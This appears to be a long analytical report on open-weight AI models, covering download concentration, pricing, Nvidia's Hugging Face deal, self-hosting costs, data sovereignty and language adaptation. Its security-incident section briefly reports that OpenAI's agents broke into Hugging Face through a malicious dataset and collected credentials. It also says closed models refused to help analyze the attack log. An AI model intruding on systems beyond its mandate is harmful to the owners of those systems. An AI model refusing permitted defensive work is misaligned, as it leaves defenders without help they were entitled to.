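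Longpre and colleagues call Hugging Face's figures by far the most reliable measure of adoption. Four of the nine work for Hugging Face, which may bias their judgment, but they admit that downloads are at best a proxy for use. A student who tries ten models for an afternoon each adds ten downloads, while a cloud company that serves Kimi K3 to a million customers may add only one.

### Measuring concentration

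The main measure in the study is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities also use. It is the sum of the squares of everyone's market shares. If ten developers each have a tenth of the downloads, the index is

10 × 0.1² = 0.10.

The index would be 1 if a single developer had all the downloads. Because each developer's share is squared, large shares count for much more than small ones, and the index mostly reflects the shares of the largest developers.

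The result depends on who gets the credit for a download. Suppose that six of the ten developers had only repackaged the same company's base model. If that company gets the credit for all six, it has 60 per cent of the market, and the index becomes

0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40.

Nothing about the downloads has changed, but the market now looks four times as concentrated.

This matters because repackaging has become very common. The most-downloaded publisher of recent models was lmstudio-community, with 16.4 per cent of downloads. It converts other developers' models into formats that run well on ordinary computers. Together with two similar groups, it had over 22 per cent. Much of their work is quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. One of the groups, comfy, published a popular copy of Wan 2.1, a video model from the Chinese company Alibaba.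 The table above counts downloads by publisher, not by original developer, so it probably understates how much people rely on Chinese base models. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen had 14 per cent of recent downloads under their own names.

The repackagers do give ordinary users something valuable, since many people couldn't run the original files. But they can't produce the next base model.

The sizes of downloaded models suggest that users have very unequal computing power. The mean size rose about 25-fold between 2023 and 2025, from 827 million parameters to 20.8 billion, while the median rose by only a quarter, from 326 million to 406 million. A few users with a lot of computing power pulled up the mean. The median download in 2025 was nearly 7,000 times smaller than Kimi K3.

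Users also know less about what they are downloading. Models with public training data made up 79 per cent of downloads up to 2022 and 39 per cent by 2025, when people downloaded open-weight models without such data more often than open-source ones for the first time. Longpre and colleagues think developers have more reason to restrict access as models become more valuable.

### Paid use

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examines spending on AI models using data from OpenRouter, a service that gives companies and programmers access to many open and closed models through one account. On average, closed models accounted for 80 per cent of the tokens and more than 95 per cent of the revenue, and cost about six times as much as open models.

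These three figures are consistent. If a given number of tokens costs $1 on open models and $6 on closed ones, then for every 100 such units, customers spend $480 on 80 closed units and $20 on 20 open ones, so 96 per cent of the $500 goes to closed models.

OpenRouter accounts for about 1 per cent of the world's spending on inference, according to MIT Sloan. The same article quotes Nagle as saying that OpenRouter's users are more willing to use open models because they come to swap between models. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data, partly because the data overrepresent models that have no API elsewhere. Customers who only want GPT-5 can go straight to OpenAI. So closed models' share of all rented inference in 2025 was probably higher than 80 per cent. But OpenRouter's data don't cover models that people run on their own machines, or ChatGPT subscriptions.

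The split has since reversed on OpenRouter. A later snapshot in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, gives open-weight models 69.1 per cent of the tokens and closed models 30.9 per cent. The platform is small, so a few large customers could account for much of the change. Closed models may also still earn most of the money. If they still cost six times as much per token, they would take about 73 per cent of the spending. Tunguz says that open models remain a fraction of overall inference.

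Business use is harder to measure, because a company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to tell anyone. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, says that more than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face to find, evaluate, customize and deploy AI. That figure could include both a bank that runs all its customer service on an open model and a start-up that tested one and decided not to use it.

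### Does the price ceiling appear in the data?

Nagle and Yue found that many customers were paying for closed models when a cheaper open model had better benchmark scores. This seems to contradict the theory that a closed model no better than an open one can't cost more than switching to the open one and running it.

Nagle and Yue calculated that if those customers had switched, average prices would have fallen by over 70 per cent. Across the whole market, the savings for 2025 would have been about $24.8 billion, with a range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion depending on the method. They also calculated the effect of moving customers of open models to closed ones, and found that the value of existing open use was at most $1.23 billion. By these estimates, most of the possible savings from open models hadn't happened yet.

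The $24.8 billion estimate is very rough because it depends on the assumptions that the other 99 per cent of the market resembles OpenRouter and that benchmark scores measure what a model is worth. Public benchmarks tend to overstate the quality of open models, so some of the "better" open models may have been worse at the customer's actual work. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, though he and Yue acknowledge that the customers may have had good reasons for their choices.

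One good reason to choose a closed model could be that the price difference is small compared with wages. In November 2025, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output, so a programming job with a million tokens of input and 100,000 of output would cost $2.25. Open models were 84 per cent cheaper on average, which would bring the cost down to 36 cents. The $1.89 saved is about two minutes' pay for a programmer who earns $60 an hour. If the closed model saves the programmer three minutes of checking, it is the better buy. A company that sorts millions of emails without anyone checking the answers would benefit much less from paying for the closed model.

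So the ceiling may exist and still be high, because the difference in value between the two models includes things that benchmarks don't measure. The data also don't show what closed models would have cost without open ones. To learn that, researchers would need to find cases where closed developers cut their prices in response to a strong open model.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites work by Demirer and colleagues, who found that open models' share of one marketplace moved with their price and ability relative to closed models, so at least some buyers compare the two. Nagle and Yue attribute the low price of open models to competition among the many companies that host them, such as Groq, Cerebras and Together AI. This competition weakens Amodei's claim that open weights mostly shift power to whoever has the computing power, at least for models small enough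 for such companies to host, though the hosts may all depend on the same few chip makers.

### Why people adopt open models or give them up

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments written between March 2023 and January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models themselves.

People on the forum gave several reasons for using open models:

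- **Reliability.** One user's work broke when a company changed its closed model without notice.
- **Privacy.** Another used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' information on a local machine.
- **Freedom to experiment.** Users who had already bought the hardware could try things without watching a meter. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens cost $20 in electricity, against $400 through the cheapest API.
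- **Fewer refusals.** Some wanted to write horror stories or erotic role-play that closed models wouldn't produce.

The complaints were about difficult installation, weaker general ability and poor handling of languages and cultures. Not everyone saved money. One user estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself compared with OpenAI's prices. The $20 figure looks much better because it excludes the cost of hardware.

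Weaker ability, trust in a familiar company and unease about Chinese models are the more likely explanations for what Nagle and Yue found. Installation can't explain it, since OpenRouter's customers don't install the models. They can also switch between models easily, although their instructions may work best with the model they are used to. Forum posts support the explanation that open models are less capable, but the forum's members are enthusiasts, and people who gave up on open models early have little reason to post there.

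Lee and colleagues also describe cooperation that download figures don't measure. One member published a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but couldn't afford to train larger versions. Several others donated computing power, trained versions with up to 30 billion parameters, and shared them in compressed formats. This is close to what people hope democratizing development will achieve. All of this work depended on a base model that Meta had paid to train, and some members said they didn't object to Meta's commercial motives as long as the releases continued.

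### What happened in the bond market

Björkegren used financial markets to test whether investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. Andrews and Farboodi had earlier found that interest rates on long-term US government bonds fell around the release of new AI models, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren repeated their study with 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025. Of these, 24 were closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The other 23 were open models, mostly from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, along with Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

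He measured how bond yields, the return investors get on a bond, changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Around the median closed release, long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points, for example from 4.25 to 4.15 per cent. Around the median open release, they rose by about the same amount. The two effects roughly cancelled out when he combined all the releases. Corporate bonds moved in a similar way, and inflation-protected bonds moved less.

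One theory is that yields depend on what people expect from the future. Someone who expects to be very rich soon, or dead, has less reason to save, so borrowers have to pay more interest. By this theory, open releases made investors think extreme outcomes were more likely, and closed releases made them think the opposite. But it is hard to see why a better closed model would make both abundance and disaster less likely. Björkegren also suggests that open models might lead more firms to borrow to invest in AI, or that investors might have different ideas about who will get the gains. Either of these would fit the argument that open weights spread economic power, but his data can't show which of the three explanations is right.

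Whether the open models were Chinese made no meaningful difference, nor did a model's performance or its distance from the frontier. That makes the licence look more important, but the whole result is open to doubt. With 47 releases and a window of 31 trading days around each, an average day falls into about two windows, and Björkegren separates the effects of overlapping releases by assuming that they add up. Yields also respond to inflation reports and central bank decisions, so the method works only if AI companies' release dates are unrelated to such news. In some of his tests, he couldn't clearly distinguish the rise around open releases from the general trend.

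Share prices would test the price ceiling more directly. If open models limit what closed developers can earn, shares in companies with a stake in closed AI should fall when a good open model appears. Björkegren found hints that US technology shares closely tied to AI did worse around open releases than around closed ones, especially in 2023 and 2024, but he considers these results too noisy to trust.

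### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Most open models reach their users through Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees who join Nvidia, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*. Lilly (2026) recalls in *It's Official* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. Delangue had also called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI".

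Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed by mid-November. In October, Justice Department officials were asking whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a "fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and Infobae's *La salida de Jensen Huang de Nvidia pone en duda el apoyo* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not said whether his departure would change its plans. Delangue promised to keep fighting for open-source AI, and Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* still gave the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date.

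Huang had promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the company's official filing contains three of his four pledges but not the one about Nvidia's chips, which rests on Huang's own statement. The filing does commit Nvidia to supporting other companies' hardware, which largely overlaps with that pledge. Nvidia could still gain an advantage while keeping every promise. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports a concern that it could make models on the site run fastest on its own chips.

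Nvidia would also get the download records. Hugging Face publishes only the last 30 days of downloads for each model, so Longpre and colleagues needed its internal databases to go back further. With these records, Nvidia could follow what 18 million developers are downloading and learn which models to optimize for before its competitors do.

If models disappeared from Hugging Face, people would keep the ones they had already downloaded, and other websites could host copies of the files. Trust would be harder to replace. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA worried that people would turn to anonymous file-sharing networks, where anyone could have tampered with the models.

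### Dependence on a few Chinese laboratories

Several Chinese laboratories have in turn had the most popular open models on OpenRouter. Tunguz describes an early lead for DeepSeek, followed by MiniMax and Moonshot's Kimi models, and later by Xiaomi's MiMo, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Hy3. A market can be competitive among laboratories and still be concentrated in one country. If six laboratories had equal shares, the concentration index would be only 0.17, which is healthy competition by the usual measure. But if all six were in China, the same index calculated by country would be 1, and the export controls that Beijing has reportedly considered could stop all of them from publishing new weights.

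American companies are trying to provide an alternative. Tunguz mentions a strong showing by Arcee, a small US laboratory, and Amazon now has Ergo. Nvidia has much larger plans, committing $26 billion to open models over five years, according to an analysis of one of its filings by the firm Galaxy, cited by Infobae. Nvidia also agreed to pay $6 billion to license the technology of Poolside, a coding start-up. Its motive is partly commercial, since big customers such as Google and OpenAI are designing their own chips, and Nvidia gains if more companies and governments train their own models on its processors.

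This spending may not continue after Huang's departure. The researcher Nathan Lambert thought losing him would be very bad for American open models, while someone at Nvidia told TechCrunch they expected no effect on Nemotron, the company's family of open models. If Nvidia keeps spending and the purchase goes through, the best-funded alternative to the Chinese laboratories will come from a company that also sells most of the chips and owns the main website for downloading models.

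## What it takes to run open models on one's own machines

Nobody can take back a model that a hospital has downloaded from Hugging Face, but the hospital still needs a machine to run it on. A $2,000 graphics card is enough for a small model. Running one of the largest models takes a server that costs about a million dollars over five years, and the hospital needs enough work for it to justify buying one.

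### How much memory a model needs

To answer at a useful speed, a machine has to hold all of a model's weights in the fast memory of its accelerators, the specialized chips that do the calculations. The minimum is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. A model with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs

30 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 billion bytes, or 15 gigabytes.

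Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that many people buy for video games, has 32 gigabytes of memory. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) puts its price at about $2,000.

Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,560 gigabytes, too much for eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes each, which have 1,536 in total. The same sum, at 4 bits for each of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, gives only 1,400 gigabytes, but K3 uses slightly more than 4 bits per parameter on average.

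The machine also needs working memory. While a model reads a document and writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process them again, and it needs separate storage for each user. K3 uses fairly little of this memory, since most of its layers store a fixed amount however long the text is. Even so, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says that K3 barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the older B200s, which have less memory. AMD ran it on eight of its own MI355X chips, so buyers have an alternative to Nvidia, although AMD is also American.

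Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, ran K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, or about $47,000 a month. That setup is a minimum for getting any answers from the model. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for efficient service, according to another Hyperstack guide.

K3 uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Most of them are divided into 896 blocks, called "experts", of which it uses 16 at a time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the number of active parameters as 104 billion. Using only these cuts the calculation per token to about a twenty-seventh of what the full model would require, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed, since the next token may need different experts.

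The table gives the memory for the weights alone. The prices for the first four models come from Pan and colleagues, who assume 8 bits per parameter. The price for K3 comes from *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), which puts a server with eight B300s at $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance.

| Model | Parameters | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Hardware and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
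| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 30 GB | 15 GB | One RTX 5090, $2,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 70 GB | 35 GB | One A100, $15,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 120 GB | 60 GB | Two A100s, $30,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | 16 A100s, $240,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Eight B300s, $1 million over five years |

Some of these pairings of model and hardware leave too little working memory. Pan and colleagues also put a 32-billion-parameter model on a 32-gigabyte card at 8 bits, which leaves none. In practice the owner would use a 4-bit version, but compressing a finished model usually makes it somewhat less accurate. Moonshot limited that loss in K3 by training it to work at 4 bits, but users who halve the file again will lose more accuracy than they would by halving an 8-bit model.

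### When owning the hardware saves money

Pan and colleagues compare buying hardware with paying for an API. If the hardware costs H, its electricity costs E a month, and an API would charge A a month for the same number of tokens, the buyer breaks even after

H ÷ (A − E) months.

For Qwen3-30B on one RTX 5090, they assume that the card works flat out during office hours and handles 114 million tokens a month. GPT-5 would cost about $808 for that many, if two-thirds of them were output. Electricity costs about $15, so the card pays for itself in 2,000 ÷ 793, or 2.5 months. (If two-thirds of the tokens were input instead, GPT-5 would cost $475 and the card would take more than four months.)

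Pan and colleagues recommend small models like this one to companies that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month. But such a company would pay only about $71 a month for GPT-5, so if the card still used $15 of electricity a month, it would take three years to pay for itself. Pan and colleagues base their recommendation on the break-even time for a workload more than eleven times as large.

The comparison with GPT-5 also mixes two decisions, which model to use and whether to own the machine. Most of the saving comes from choosing an open model, which a company can also rent. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) uses API prices from $0.15 to $0.60 per million tokens. At $0.60, the 114 million tokens would cost $68 a month, about $740 less than with GPT-5. Owning the card would save only another $53 a month, before counting the price of the card. At $0.15, renting would cost $2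 a month more than the electricity, and the card would wear out decades before it paid for itself.

A card can do much better than this if many people use it at once. Much of the time it takes to produce a token is spent moving weights from memory to the chip's processing units, and the same weights can then serve dozens of requests together. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) assumes 30 million tokens a day, about eight times as many as Pan and colleagues. At that volume, a $2,000 card would pay for itself in about 15 months, even against an API that charges $0.15 per million tokens. But our company, with 10 million tokens a month, would take seven and a half years to use as many tokens as the paper assumes in one month.

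*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured how much this matters by running the small Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 rented at $6.98 an hour and sending the model requests at different rates. Each request had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens.

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Typical wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 5 | $1.54 | 0.04 seconds |
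| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |

The chip costs the same every hour, so doubling the number of requests nearly halves the cost per token until the chip is full. After that, further requests only make people wait longer. Patil found that calculators that assume the chip is always full, including the one by Pan and colleagues, can understate the cost by a factor of 17 to 36 at one request per second, depending on the model.

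One request per second comes to 86,400 a day. A hospital where 5,000 employees each ask ten questions a day would send only 50,000. If it rented Patil's chip around the clock to run a very small model, it would pay about $13 per million output tokens. Google's list price for output from Gemini 3.1 Pro was $12. Google would also charge for input, so the hospital might still save a little, but far less than a calculator would show.

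*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* is even more pessimistic. It finds that a rented A100 costs $2,241 a month and would have to process between 3.7 and 14.9 billion tokens in that time to be cheaper than an API, but can produce only about 288 million. That is around 156 tokens per second when in use, which suggests that the machine was answering one request at a time. Patil's H100 reached 6,238 tokens per second under full load, or more than 16 billion a month. The paper's conclusion therefore seems right for a lightly used machine but wrong for a busy one.

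For Kimi K3, the million-dollar server comes to about $16,900 a month. Pan and colleagues list prices for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If an API charged those prices for the same work, with two input tokens for every output token, it would cost $21 per million output tokens, including the input. The server would then have to produce about 800 million output tokens a month to break even. K3 always reasons before it answers, and users pay for the reasoning too. If the reasoning and answer together take 2,000 tokens, a ministry would need roughly 900 employees each asking 20 questions every working day to reach that volume.

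A ministry might need more than one server to handle many users at once, because a server that barely holds the model has little working memory left for their requests. A ministry that can't tolerate failures would want a spare anyway.

Staff costs could change the result more than anything else, and Pan and colleagues say they leave them out. If the ministry hired one engineer for $12,500 a month, an invented but plausible figure, it would need about 1,600 employees to break even instead of 900. At the small company, an hour of a technician's time each month could cost as much as the card saves.

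### Legal reasons to keep data in the building

For many public bodies and regulated firms, price matters less than who can see the data. European data protection law lets a hospital hire another company to process patients' records, but the hospital remains responsible for them. It needs a contract with that company and a legal basis for any transfer outside the European Union. Doctors and lawyers must also keep their patients' and clients' information confidential, a duty that some countries enforce through criminal law. A hospital that runs the model on its own machines doesn't have to send the records to another company. It still needs a lawful reason to put them into a model and has to control which employees can do so.

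Customers outside the United States also have reason to worry about the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities order an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data are on a server in Paris. ciphertalk's *Sovereign Compute* recalls that Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that it couldn't guarantee to keep such data from American authorities, even in a product it marketed as sovereign. The newsletter calls the older assurances a "polite fiction". That may be a little harsh, because the testimony was about what the authorities could demand and didn't show that they had taken any French data.

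The table shows what this means for a French hospital. The model's country of origin makes no difference, whether the hospital uses a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 on an American host or an American model on a Chinese host.

| Where the model runs | Who outside the hospital handles its data | Could American authorities order them to hand it over? |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model through an American company's API | The developer | Yes |
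| An open model on an American company's cloud in Paris | The cloud company | Yes |
| An open model on a French company's cloud | The cloud company | Only if it falls under American jurisdiction |
| An open model on the hospital's own servers | Nobody | There is nobody to order, unless the hospital itself falls under American jurisdiction |

Encryption only partly protects data on someone else's machines. A hospital can encrypt the records it stores there and keep the key, but a model normally has to work on readable text.

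American operators are also hard to avoid. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them by investment value. This first estimate from public data suggests that a government can pay for a data centre on its own soil and still leave the contents within reach of a foreign court.

### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

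Banks, hospitals and armies that run models privately have no duty to publish what this costs or how often the models are wrong, and armies have good reasons not to. Hugging Face, by contrast, had to explain itself because somebody had broken into its systems. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

The attack began when a malicious dataset uploaded to Hugging Face made one of the machines that process datasets run the attackers' code. From there the agents collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The language models that Hugging Face already used to sort its security alerts helped it notice the intrusion.

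After the closed models had refused the job, Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 on the company's own infrastructure to analyze the attackers' log. The model helped them reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* confirms that Hugging Face had begun this work with its own open-source models before OpenAI got in touch.

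The company says a second benefit was that neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials left its systems. Even if closed models stopped refusing such work, a defender using one would still have to send the log to its developer.

Hugging Face doesn't report an error rate, the cost or the hardware it used, and its business depends on open models. Its account is therefore good evidence that self-hosting can work in an emergency, but weak evidence of how well it works. The company was also unusually well prepared, with its own chips and people who already knew how to use the model. It advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready before an incident. A commenter on the post, answering a question about organizations with few chips, said that four of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers can run GLM-5.2 well enough. If that is right, a medium-sized company could follow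 Hugging Face's advice.

But the attackers got in even though Hugging Face ran its own infrastructure. Self-hosting keeps a hospital's data away from the model's supplier but does nothing to stop an intruder. The hospital must also do jobs that a big cloud company would otherwise do, such as installing security fixes and watching for break-ins at the weekend.

The software that runs the model can add security risks. The command vLLM recommends for starting K3 includes the option "trust-remote-code", which lets the server run code that comes with the model. Intruders got into Hugging Face in two ways, one of which was a similar weakness in a dataset loader that ran code from elsewhere. At release, K3 also depended on several pieces of unfinished software. A careful hospital would read the model's code before running it and keep the server off the internet, but then someone has to transfer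 every update by hand.

### Where AI computing is, and who owns it

An organization that can't buy its own machines has to rent them, and what it can rent depends a lot on where it is. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, separates three questions that governments often treat as one: how much AI computing capacity is in a country, which country's companies own it, and which country's companies supply the chips.

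Researchers counted the cloud regions, or clusters of connected data centres, of nine big providers from the United States, China and Europe that together have about 70 per cent of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of the 225 regions had AI accelerators. These were in 33 countries, nine of which had only chips suited to running models, not training them. Brazil was the only country in South America with accelerators, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

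The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives the figures on ownership.

| | AI cloud regions on its territory | AI cloud regions that its companies run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (territory) or Europe (companies) | 27 | 6 |
| Everywhere else | 57 | Not counted |

So American companies run at least 61 of these regions outside the United States, and foreign companies run at least 21 of the 27 in the European Union. The chip supply is even more lopsided, with American companies supplying over 95 per cent of the accelerators, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which uses the Oxford data.

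The census records which types of chip each region offers but not how many, a limitation of the method that OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges. A region with a few hundred accelerators counts as much as one with a hundred thousand, so the real inequality is probably greater. The census also leaves out universities, private clusters and small local cloud companies, so a country with no region on the list can still have some computing power of its own.

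Other computing infrastructure is also concentrated in high-income countries. The World Bank reports that the United States hosted 50 per cent of the world's secure internet servers in 2024 and other high-income countries 41 per cent. Per person, the United States had 200 times as many as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as low-income ones. These are mostly ordinary servers, so the figures are a better measure of a country's data centres in general than of its capacity for AI. High-income countries also had 97 per cent of the capacity of the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers in June 2025, though that understates China's share because its laboratories have largely stopped submitting their best machines to the list.

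*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) repeats a classification of countries by computing capacity. Countries with enough to develop AI form the "Compute North", those that can mainly run it form the "Compute South", and the rest form the "Compute Desert".

A lack of local computing is less of an obstacle for someone who only wants to run an open model. A clinic in Nairobi can buy an RTX 5090 or rent a server in South Africa. The Decoder describes Kenyan start-ups that work at night because renting computing overseas is cheaper then. Renting abroad makes the user depend on a foreign company and its government again, but less than a closed model does, because the user keeps the weights and can look for another server.

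### Money, electricity and people

Capital may be the hardest of these to find. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* lists a €200 billion investment plan in the European Union, a $4 billion pledge in Brazil, and a $500 million project to build five data centres in Africa. Per inhabitant, that is about €440 in the European Union, $19 in Brazil and 33 cents in Africa, though the comparison is rough because the plans differ in kind and duration. The Decoder mentions a single OpenAI project in Texas that costs $60 billion, 120 times as much as the African one.

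Electricity is a small part of the cost of running a model. Pan and colleagues' 16 A100s for Kimi K2 draw 6.4 kilowatts in total, which costs about $170 a month if they run during office hours at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The hardware costs $4,000 a month when spread over five years. In a country where electricity is three times as expensive, the monthly bill would rise by only $340, before cooling.

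Power cuts are worse, because the owner keeps paying for idle hardware. If the power fails for a third of the hours in which people need the model, each answer costs about 50% more. National projects, by contrast, can strain a grid or a water supply, and *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes computing as the part of sovereign AI with the largest physical footprint.

Running open models also takes skilled people, who are harder to count than machines. The Decoder describes Nicolás Wolovick, a computer science professor in Córdoba, Argentina, who does AI research in a converted classroom with outdated chips. ITPro reports the concern that people like his students will leave for countries with better machines. Their departure would hurt self-hosting, since they would have installed and repaired the models at home. An open model saves a poor country the cost of training,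 but the country still has to employ someone who knows how to run it.

### Small models, shared machines and local hosts

The cheapest remedy is to use a smaller model. Pan and colleagues collected figures for Qwen3-30B and GPT-5, both from 2025. Qwen3-30B scored within two percentage points of GPT-5 on a set of mathematics problems and slightly above it on a coding test, but it got 29 per cent of difficult science questions wrong, against 15 per cent for GPT-5. So a small model may be nearly as good at routine work but make about twice as many mistakes on hard questions. It could be acceptable for sorting letters or searching a hospital's own guidelines, but it would be a poor choice for finding the one dangerous drug interaction in a long record, unless a doctor checked every answer.

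Sharing machines addresses the problem Patil measured. Ten hospitals that each send one request per second would together pay $69.80 an hour for one H100 each. If they shared one H100, they would pay $6.98 in total, 90 per cent less, and wait about a hundredth of a second longer for each answer to begin. But they would have to agree on who pays and whose requests go first when the machine is full, and their patients' data would pass through a shared system, which would be a more attractive target for attackers.

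A government could run such a pool, and several plan to. But it risks buying more chips than it can keep busy, which would make every answer as expensive as on Patil's nearly idle machine. Brookings (2026) warns that sovereign AI can lead to duplicated or stranded public investment, and considers control of the full stack infeasible for almost any country. In much of Africa, the problem is too little computing capacity. Cassava Technologies, the company behind the five data centres, expects them to meet only a fraction of the continent's needs.

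A local company could also host open models for many customers, which would spread the cost in the same way and let it employ the engineers that a small clinic can't afford. The clinic would have to trust the host with its data, and should check who owns the host, since a local subsidiary of an American company doesn't solve the CLOUD Act problem. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that the products Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI sell under the name of sovereignty can increase domestic control over computing and data, but often rearrange a country's dependence instead of removing it.

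For most hospitals, banks and ministries, hosting by a domestic company is probably the best of the three options for large models. Buying a server makes sense for an organization with thousands of regular users, or with data it can't let any outsider see. A smaller organization could keep a $2,000 graphics card for its most confidential work and send the rest to the host. If the host raised its prices or was sold to a foreign company, the customer could run the same model with another host, which no customer of a closed model can count on.

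## Experiments in adapting open models to local languages

A clinic in Addis Ababa could have a graphics card, an open model and a technician, and still find that the model is bad at Amharic. Since the weights are open, someone can train the model on more Amharic text and publish the result. Researchers have adapted open models to dozens of languages this way. Test scores usually go up, sometimes by a lot, and the main training run can cost as little as a few thousand dollars. But the advantage over general models shrinks as those models improve, and higher test scores don't show whether people use the adapted model.

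### Too little text

English makes up about 40 per cent of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, but about 90 per cent of the text that Meta used to train Llama 2. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimated the language mix of other open models' training data by having each model write 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and counting the passages in each language. The estimated mixes leaned much more heavily towards English than the web does. This imbalance affects even arithmetic. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 96 per cent of a set of school maths problems in English, but only 74 per cent of the same problems in Swahili.

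Many languages have little text to add to a model's training data. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined three large collections and got 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili, 350 million of Zulu and 93 million of Oromo, which has tens of millions of speakers. Gordon (2026) makes the same point in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* about Cantonese, which has around 80 million speakers but far less written text than Mandarin.

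### What tokenizers add to the cost

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. Its developer builds the vocabulary of tokens from a large sample of text, usually by merging the pieces that most often occur together. If the sample is mostly English, a word like "hospital" gets its own token, while a Bengali word may be split into several. Users can't change the vocabulary without changing the model.

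Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 short texts from Python programming lessons and counted the tokens in each version. The table gives the average number of tokens for each token of the English version. The last column shows how much text, measured in English tokens, would fit into a model that can take in 128,000 tokens at once.

| Language | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | What fits with Qwen2.5's tokenizer |
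|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 128,000 |
| Arabic | 1.44 | 1.70 | 75,300 |
| Bengali | 1.56 | 4.50 | 28,400 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 4.86 | 26,300 |
| Tamil | 2.09 | 6.55 | 19,500 |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 3.18 | 40,300 |

Suppose a lesson takes 1,000 tokens in English. The Bengali version takes about 1,560 on GPT-4o, so at $2.50 per million tokens, reading a thousand lessons costs $3.90 instead of $2.50. On Qwen2.5, the Bengali version takes 4,500 tokens. A school that runs Qwen2.5 on its own graphics card doesn't pay by the token, but each answer takes 4.5 times as long to generate, so a card that could generate ten English answers a minute would generate about two in Bengali.

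Speakers checked only the Bengali and Hindi translations. The texts also keep English programming terms, which makes the Bengali ratio lower than it would be for ordinary prose.

Roy and colleagues conclude that commercial developers have put more effort into languages other than English than developers of open models have. That was a fair assessment of Qwen2.5, but newer open models have caught up. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared 11 tokenizers on African languages, and the two best on average belonged to open models, Google's Gemma 4 and Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5's tokenizer produced 7.36 times as many tokens per word for Amharic as for English, while Gemma 4's produced 2.47 times as many.

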